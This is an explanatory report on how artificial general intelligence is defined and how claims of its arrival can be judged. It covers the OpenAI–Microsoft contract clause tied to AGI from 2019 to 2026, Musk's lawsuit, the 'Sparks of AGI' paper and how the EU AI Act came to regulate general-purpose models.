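# Policy Responses to the Arrival of AGI, and How to Evaluate Claims That It Has Arrived

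## What AGI means and what it is to claim that it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a broad range of tasks roughly as well as humans or better. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few, such as playing chess. There is no agreed definition of AGI more precise than this. Researchers, companies and officials differ on what to measure and which people to compare AI with.

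The disagreement was mostly academic for a long time, but it now matters in practice because companies have signed contracts and lawmakers have drafted bills that depend on the idea of AGI, and because prominent people have begun to make arrival claims (statements that an existing system is AGI). An arrival claim is a premature declaration if it is made before the evidence shows that the system meets the definition the claimant or the audience relies on. Judging an arrival claim therefore requires knowing which definition applies and who has the authority to say that a system meets it (the certifier).

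### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He worried about a war machine that could run without people.

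AI researchers arrived at the same phrase separately. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. When he asked friends for alternatives, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had doubts about the name from the start because, in his view, no real intelligence is totally general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and co-wrote both of its frameworks for measuring AGI.

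### The main families of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups current definitions of AGI into five families, according to what each counts as achieving it, and separately lists a position that rejects the attempt to define AGI.

The most familiar definitions are based on task performance and count a system as AGI if it does at least as well as people on most cognitive tasks. Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* cites a version from the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, who defines AGI as at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things they do. Such a definition is easy to apply once the tasks and the group of people to compare it with are fixed. Aguilera Briones objects that the party making the claim usually chooses the tasks.

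Other definitions of AGI are economic and based on the work a system can do. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which occupations count, how much the systems may cost or how much supervision they may need, and the Charter names nobody to decide when a system has met it. A deeper objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap, and some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear market price.

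*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a scale rather than a single threshold. It rates a system on breadth (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and depth (how well it does them compared with people). The scale has five levels above Level 0, which means no AI. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

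| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
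| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To count as general, a system must reach the stated performance on most non-physical, cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's economic definition is closer to "Virtuoso", so two people who both say "AGI" can mean systems two levels apart. The scale is coarser for breadth, with only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose five grades of generality instead.

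Another approach compares a system with people faculty by faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including memory and reasoning. Burnell and colleagues use their own list of ten faculties and compare systems with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This approach considers the whole profile, so excelling at mathematics does not make up for lacking memory.

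François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it started with, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Chollet rejects skill itself as the measure because, with unlimited training data, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that would generalise to almost nothing else. He does not present his definition as the only correct one. It treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI.

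Finally, some researchers would drop the term, at least as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" and hides disputes about values. They want several specific goals instead. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are general at all, and argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI should specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out another problem with the word "general". In psychology, general intelligence refers to the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. It is a correlation between abilities and does not measure how many abilities someone has.

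### One system, several verdicts

In this hypothetical example, everyone accepts the same facts about an AI system called Alder. Its developer picked 200 written tasks, such as drafting contracts and fixing code, and Alder beats the average university graduate on 180 of them. It reaches the level of the median skilled adult on 60% of a much wider range of cognitive tasks. It cannot recall on Friday what a user taught it on Monday. It needs thousands of worked examples to learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, while a person needs three. Experienced workers in most occupations still do their jobs better than Alder does.

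| Way of defining AGI | Deciding fact | Is Alder AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Beats the average graduate on 180 of 200 tasks | Yes |
| Economic substitution | Workers still do better in most occupations | No |
| Levels of breadth and depth | Median of skilled adults on 60% of tasks | "Emerging AGI"; "Competent AGI" only if 60% is enough |
| Cognitive profile | No lasting memory | No |
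| Efficiency in learning new skills | Thousands of examples where a person needs three | No |
| Dropping the term | None | No verdict |

It is unclear whether Alder's 60% is enough for it to count as general. Morris and colleagues write that a system passing the majority of a suitable set of tests can count as general for practical purposes. In a footnote, they decline to set a figure but say they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100%. Alder qualifies if a simple majority is enough, but not if the threshold is very high.

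Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a task-performance definition could support the conclusion. Much depended on the phrase "well-educated adult", which can suggest two different standards. Beating such a person at many tasks, taken one at a time, is far easier than matching the same person in every domain at once. The argument shows only that systems meet the easier standard, but it sounds more impressive because the phrase also suggests the harder one. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so others need to check his verdicts, but the phrase is ambiguous whether or not those verdicts hold.

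The question can still be answered in clear cases. A pocket calculator is not AGI under any family of definitions that gives a yes-or-no answer, and a system that could learn any job as fast as a person and then do it better would be AGI under all of them. It is harder to answer for systems that are far above people in some areas and far below them in others.

### Capability, reliability, spread and effect

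Even people who share a definition can talk past each other, because "AGI is here" may refer to four different things.

Morris and colleagues base their levels of AGI on capability, meaning what a system can do in tests. They think a demonstration should be enough, since requiring deployment would add legal and social hurdles that are not technical.

Reliability is how consistently the system performs in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially a task with many steps. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step job without a mistake only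 about 36% of the time. An average success rate also doesn't show which answers are wrong, so users who cannot tell for themselves have to check every answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then, with equal confidence, get a very similar one wrong.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory. A score obtained with one harness may not carry over to the product customers use.

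Spread is how widely people and firms have adopted a system. A capable system may go unused because the law forbids it or because nobody has reorganised the work around it. Effect is what changes as a result of adoption, for example in employment, economic growth or military power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

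A claim that AGI has arrived may be about capability, reliability, spread or effects. A developer that announces test scores is making a claim about capability. A manager who says that the system can now run a department unsupervised is making one about reliability, and someone who points out that most offices use it is making one about spread. Some definitions require an effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a threshold of $100 billion in profits. The evidence depends on the kind of claim. Developers hold most of the test results, while effects on employment show up in official statistics, often much later.

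AI could also have large effects without being generally capable. Todd discusses "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined as AI that could cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system that was superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs might qualify. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for such change could prepare too late.

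### Superintelligence and consciousness

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. It is the top level for general systems on the DeepMind scale, at which no human can match the system on a wide range of tasks. Stockfish plays chess better than any person but is not a superintelligence, because it only plays chess. Under most definitions, a system could be AGI and still perform worse than the best human experts in many fields.

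Some people expect the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be short-lived. Gubrud argued in 1997 that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, since a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without 20 years of schooling. His prediction about what would follow AGI is no reason to use the two words interchangeably, though people often do. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives the mission of OpenAI, which he heads, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He does not define AGI in that document, and he also warns against a few companies controlling superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats his growing preference for the word "superintelligence" as a sign that the goal itself has shifted.

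Consciousness is also a separate matter. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious", and Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness from their requirements, partly because scientists have no agreed way to measure it. The older phrase "strong AI" still causes confusion because some writers use it for AGI, while the philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly for that reason. In any of the measurement families, a claim that AGI has arrived does not imply that the system feels anything, and showing that it feels nothing would not refute the claim.

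### Two ways for a government to be wrong

A government can err in two ways when someone claims that AGI has arrived. If it acts on a false claim, it may restrict systems that pose little danger or spend heavily to prepare for a wave of unemployment that does not come, and people will find the next warning harder to believe. If it fails to act on a true claim, safeguards and support for workers will arrive late, perhaps after irreversible harm.

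Lowering the bar for declaring that AGI has arrived tends to reduce missed arrivals but increase false alarms. Where to set the bar depends on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones observes that false alarms are acceptable when a definition is meant to prompt early protective action, but not when it is meant to settle a binding public question. A single definition is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

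A correct finding that AGI has not arrived can also mislead, because a system well short of AGI might still be dangerous. Morris and colleagues point out that the order in which a system gains its skills matters for safety, and that strong knowledge of chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination. False claims that AGI has arrived can make governments slower to recognise true ones. Todd, who concluded in early 2026 that AGI had not arrived, worried that people who hear that it has, but see little change around them, will decide that AGI was never a serious matter.

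## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract that depended on AGI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement in which money and legal rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft helped fund OpenAI's research and received a licence to the results, but the licence excluded AGI. The arrival of AGI was therefore a trigger, meaning a condition in a contract or law that brings rights or duties into force. The companies changed the condition several times and then dropped it. They kept most of the contract secret, so some terms are known from press reports and evidence in a lawsuit.

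| Terms | Who decided | What a "yes" would have done |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Put the AGI system outside Microsoft's licence |
| From 2023 (reported) | The board, by a method Microsoft had to approve | Ended Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declared, an expert panel verified | Ended exclusivity and revenue sharing, but left Microsoft a licence to 2032 |
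| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

### The 2019 licence

When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI needed money for computing and thought building its own product would change its focus. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose which technologies to license and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. According to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times, AGI was excluded to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

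The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a brief TechYes item, reports that the 36-page contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, instead uses the economic definition from OpenAI's Charter. A highly autonomous system that did most ordinary jobs better than the people who hold them, but was not a world expert in anything, could therefore have met the contract's definition without meeting the one OpenAI gave the public.

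As VentureBeat reported in 2023, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to decide when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. A decision that it had would have denied Microsoft access to the most valuable thing OpenAI had made and left OpenAI free to sell it elsewhere, share it or withhold it.

The wording gave the board little guidance. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls the clause neither concrete nor easily observable and asks, for example, whether anyone can measure a system's performance at work before the system is in real use. If the board had declared that AGI had arrived, Microsoft could have contested both the measurement and the board's reading of the definition.

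### The profit test

In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the companies reportedly added a condition called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI had capped the profits each investor could receive. According to The Decoder, the new condition would end Microsoft's exclusive rights if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors, even if it had not yet done so. Microsoft had to approve the method the board used, so the board could no longer certify AGI entirely on its own.

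Reports differ on the details. The Decoder gives the maximum as $92 billion for Microsoft. Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that put the total for the earliest investors, including Microsoft, at about $100 billion. It is also unclear how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents it as an addition, so that a system would have to both outperform humans at most valuable work and be highly profitable. But "sufficient AGI" looks more like a separate way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

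Evidence from the trial supports the $92 billion figure. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of that size on a total investment of $13 billion in a January 2023 memo to the company's board. A footnote showed the amount growing by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. If the AGI test followed the investors' maximum, the amount needed to meet it would also have risen by 20% a year, regardless of progress in AI research.

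Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on prices, competition, regulation and the cost of computing. Two companies could own identical models, but one might have no rivals and earn $100 billion, while the other has five rivals with equally good models and must charge little more than its costs. Under a profit test, only the first company would have AGI. A narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements might also pass the test, while a system that could do any job would fail if competition kept its price low enough.

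The threshold also depended on the investors' terms. If Microsoft had invested half as much under the same cap, the maximum return would have been half as large, and a less lucrative system would have met the threshold. A test of what a system *could* earn can be applied before the profits are earned, but it requires a forecast based on an assumed price, market share and number of years. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

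The test is easier to understand as a repayment term. It let Microsoft keep its exclusive rights until the technology could earn enough to pay investors everything they were due, and then released OpenAI from them. A source told The Information that Microsoft would also get access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost less from a finding that AGI had arrived than public descriptions of the clause implied.

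### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

In *Complaint* (2024), Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was AGI. Microsoft's exclusive licence of September 2020 covered only pre-AGI technology, so Musk argued that it had never covered GPT-4. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known mainly from a Reuters report.

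His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants, and had scored 77% on a sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

This evidence fell short of the contract's definition. The complaint argued that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the contract required a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work, and none of the scores showed that GPT-4 was highly autonomous, which the contract also required. Musk's general description of AGI, a machine with human-like intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, was much easier to satisfy.

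Musk had a better argument about the board, which would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days, and most of the directors left. Microsoft gained an observer seat on the board. Musk alleged that Altman had chosen the new directors with Microsoft's blessing, and that they would have every reason to delay a finding of AGI indefinitely because it would deprive Microsoft of OpenAI's best technology. Even if he was wrong about how the directors were chosen, declaring AGI would have been costly for OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft for computing and was still waiting for most of the $10 billion.

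The trial, held in a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026, did not answer the question about GPT-4. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury considered claims that OpenAI and two of its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

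### The 2025 dispute and the expert panel

By 2025 Microsoft was worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, whereas Musk had predicted that it would do so too late. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The AGI clause became part of the bargaining. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) relayed a report in June that Microsoft wanted the clause removed.

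The two companies also disagreed about the technology. According to OODA Loop's summary of a newspaper report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both views may have been sincere, but each served the interests of the company that held it.

A declaration that AGI had arrived could have left Microsoft without OpenAI's AGI and unable to build its own, because the contract barred it from doing so until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Microsoft could have alleged bad faith in court, as Windows Central points out, but a judge would then have had to interpret the same vague definition of AGI. OpenAI was also under pressure, because $10 billion from the investor SoftBank depended on a deal with Microsoft before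 the end of the year. Tom's Hardware quotes a Financial Times source who called the clause a "negotiating chit".

The companies settled in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27% in the new corporation, worth about $135 billion, and permission to pursue AGI alone or with others. According to GeekWire, the deal also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. That left no maximum return on which to base a profit test for AGI, and the companies did not publish a replacement definition.

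A verified declaration of AGI now had smaller consequences. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It would lose its exclusive rights, and OpenAI could sell access to its models for other companies' software through cloud services other than Microsoft's Azure. Revenue sharing would end, and so would Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. Microsoft would also be free of the limits on computing power that applied to any AGI it developed with OpenAI's technology, though these were far above what developers used for the leading models of the time.

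Siegler, a technology columnist, thought the panel was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board, which he called a huge conflict of interest. But he doubted that experts could apply a definition that the companies could not agree on. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticizes the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Neither chief executive seemed to find the concept useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had said in August that AGI was "not a super useful term", and that Nadella had called claiming such a milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

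The panel also protected only against a premature declaration of AGI, which was Microsoft's worry. Nothing in the published terms let it begin an inquiry itself, so it offered no remedy if OpenAI delayed a declaration, as Musk had predicted. That risk was probably smaller by then, because OpenAI would have saved money if the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived.

### From a trigger to fixed dates

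On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their deal still stood (OpenAI, 2026). It said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The certifier and the consequences of a finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI were therefore the same as they had been since October, but outsiders could not tell how the contract defined AGI.

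The clause was gone two months later, under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. The amendment keeps Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but makes it non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total that GeekWire, citing The Information, puts at $38 billion. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

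OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, but it could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but it no longer had to give OpenAI 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models. Under the announced terms, the companies have no reason to argue about whether a system is AGI.

Difficulty defining AGI may not have been the main reason for the change. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

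### What the clause shows about AGI as a trigger

Everyone involved in deciding whether AGI had arrived had an interest in the outcome, and those interests changed with each new deal. In 2023 OpenAI had reason to avoid upsetting Microsoft, its main funder, but by 2025 it had reason to escape Microsoft's exclusive rights. A rule that guards only against declaring AGI too early, or only against declaring it too late, can therefore become the wrong safeguard after one renegotiation. An independent certifier would need members whom neither company controls, published criteria, and the power to assess whether AGI has arrived without waiting for a declaration.

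The vague definition caused little trouble while AGI seemed remote. It became a source of leverage once OpenAI's executives said AGI was close, because neither company could predict what a court would decide. The profit test was more precise, but it measured what a system could earn rather than what it could do.

Fixed dates avoid both problems, because the end of 2030 is not open to dispute. They suit two companies that are dividing revenue and need to plan. But they don't serve the purpose for which OpenAI reportedly wanted the exclusion. If OpenAI builds AGI before 2032, Microsoft will have a licence to it, however powerful it is. Fixed dates would be less suitable for a law meant to prevent harm from powerful AI, because the harm might come before the date.

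In September 2026, about four months after the trigger disappeared, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it. This timing does not prove that OpenAI had been waiting for the clause to go, since Brockman was promoting a new model at the time, and under the October 2025 terms OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare AGI while the clause was in force.

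## The 2023 "Sparks of AGI" paper and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft Research reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks" of AGI. The European Union was then two years into negotiating the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Nine months later negotiators agreed to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. The researchers' claim had no legal force and no certifier ruled on it, so it could affect the Act only by changing what legislators thought or how urgently they acted.

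### What Microsoft's researchers did and claimed

According to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), the team worked with an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They spent several months giving it unusual tasks and recording its answers. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes some of these tasks. When asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 proposed arranging the eggs on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top as a flat base for the bottle and nail. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and a program that drew a unicorn. When the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked for a unicorn again, GPT-4 put the horn back.

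The researchers concluded that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. By AGI they meant a system at the human level, and they called GPT-4 only a first step towards more general systems, according to The Decoder. This is a weaker claim than saying AGI has arrived, and it fits "Emerging AGI", the first level of the DeepMind scale. The paper's title was bolder than its claim. Lead author Sébastien Bubeck and Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and chose a phrase that would capture other researchers' imagination.

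Critics objected to the method as well as the title. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of big companies turning research papers into publicity, and pointed to the introduction's admission that the approach is subjective and informal. Outside experts could not check the results because the researchers had used a version of GPT-4 without the later training against harmful content. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that humanlike text came from anything like human reasoning. Even Ece Kamar, a co-author, said that the model's behaviours were not always consistent.

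Memorisation is a further difficulty, because a model trained on vast amounts of text may have seen something very like the test question, and OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's training data. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) proposes testing a model on work that appeared after its training data ends. For instance, evaluators could take a model trained only on text older than the Bitcoin white paper, give it the earlier research behind that paper, and ask it to produce an equivalent design. The Microsoft tests were much less rigorous. They are good evidence that GPT-4 could do surprising things in many fields, but not of how often it failed.

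### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

"General-purpose AI" here refers to models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that other companies can adapt to many tasks, and not to AGI. The treatment of these models changed with almost every draft of the Act.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Exempt unless used for a high-risk purpose |
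| First half of 2022 | French draft in the Council | Some duties for systems that may have high-risk uses |
| Late 2022 | Council's agreed position | Similar scope, with the Commission to specify the duties later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all "foundation models", and more for generative ones |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those posing "systemic risk" |

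The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had based the Act's rules on how AI is used. Software that screens job applicants would face strict rules, unlike a spam filter. But a general-purpose model can do both jobs, so no single use determines its risk. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out this gap in August 2021. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

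National governments, which negotiate in the Council, tried to fill the gap before ChatGPT existed. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a history of the drafting, shows that they argued mainly about who should bear responsibility. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards criticised the Slovenian draft for putting the burden on companies that adapt a model. Those companies often cannot see the model's training data or change how it works, while the large suppliers that can do both would escape responsibility. The French draft gave suppliers duties. The US government objected in autumn 2022 that suppliers may not know what their customers do with a system. The Council's agreed position kept the wording of a Czech draft from late September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

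Parliament took longer to address general-purpose AI. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led its work on the Act, left it out of their 2022 draft report, although the legal affairs committee later proposed limited duties. As late as February 2023, Tudorache said the Act would not cover generative AI in depth. *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (Coulter and Mukherjee) quotes him as being "more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator". He changed his mind within weeks. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, he and Benifei presented a plan for outside auditors to examine such systems for performance, predictability and safety, according to *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023).

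The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing the Sparks paper and OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, but did not claim that AGI had arrived. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. According to China Daily (2023), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation.

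No laboratory-wide pause followed, but Parliament rewrote its rules in April and adopted them in June. The final negotiations were harder because France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. In December, however, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

### Did the warnings or ChatGPT change the law?

On 17 April the twelve members of Parliament drafting the Act published an open letter calling for action (European Parliament, 2023). They wrote that public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement had prompted them to reconsider their work. They then "took note" of the pause letter, sharing some of its concerns but rejecting its "more alarmist statements", and promised rules designed for foundation models. They did not mention AGI or the Sparks paper. The documented link between Microsoft's researchers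 and Parliament is therefore a footnote in the pause letter, which the legislators only partly endorsed.

The timing also suggests that the warnings played a modest role. Benifei and Tudorache proposed audits eight days before the date on the pause letter, and before the Sparks paper came out. After the letter, members of Parliament dropped the idea of classifying ChatGPT and similar systems as high-risk, which made Parliament's plans milder in that respect. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, credits technology companies with the change. Whatever the reason, the change is hard to explain if fear of AGI was the main influence on the drafting.

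ChatGPT's popularity better explains the hurry. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and write that this popularity surprised EU legislators. ChatGPT and similar systems led members to postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* quotes Benifei calling ChatGPT "a wake-up call". Uuk also credits ChatGPT, rather than his own institute's letter, with making the gap "politically impossible to ignore".

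An undramatic aim also recurs in the documents, which is to share responsibilities more fairly between the companies that build AI models and those that use them. Late in the negotiations, the Council of the EU explained in a note that both institutions had added provisions for this purpose. Edwards had made much the same point before anyone outside OpenAI had seen GPT-4.

The warnings may have had more effect on the extra duties for models posing systemic risk. In September 2023 the Commission's president quoted to Parliament a statement by AI developers and academics that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*). The following month the Commission suggested two tiers of duties. According to his biography, Uuk helped shape the provisions on systemic risk. This sequence suggests that the warnings had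 some influence, but the negotiations were private, and the speech was about future danger rather than any claim that AGI had arrived.

### Four ways a premature declaration can shape rules

A premature declaration that AGI has arrived can affect regulation even if no law refers to AGI. It can create urgency, draw attention from present harms to future ones, give whoever makes it influence over the rules, or make people complacent when nothing dramatic follows. The available examples are mostly claims that AGI was near, so they are indirect evidence about the effects of premature declarations.

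OpenAI's o3 model prompted urgent commentary. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar problems. The human benchmark was 85%, and the best AI score earlier that year had been 5%. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib concluded in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (2024) that such capabilities required "immediate regulatory action", including international coordination and plans for displaced workers. They thought it largely irrelevant whether o3 met an academic definition of AGI.

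That was a lot to conclude from one set of puzzles. With less computing power, o3 had scored 75.7%, below the human benchmark, and the commentary quotes Chollet, who helped create the test, as saying that AGI will have arrived only when it is impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The commentary's stronger argument rests on an earlier model, o1, whose results on questions about laboratory biology bear directly on whether AI could help someone make a weapon. The commentary is clear evidence that a striking score can lead legal experts to demand action, but not that any government acted on it.

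The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm existing systems do to people. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concern about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that AI had the best chance of solving climate change. Von der Leyen's speech shows a trace of the same shift away from present harms, since extinction was the only threat from AI that she spelled out.

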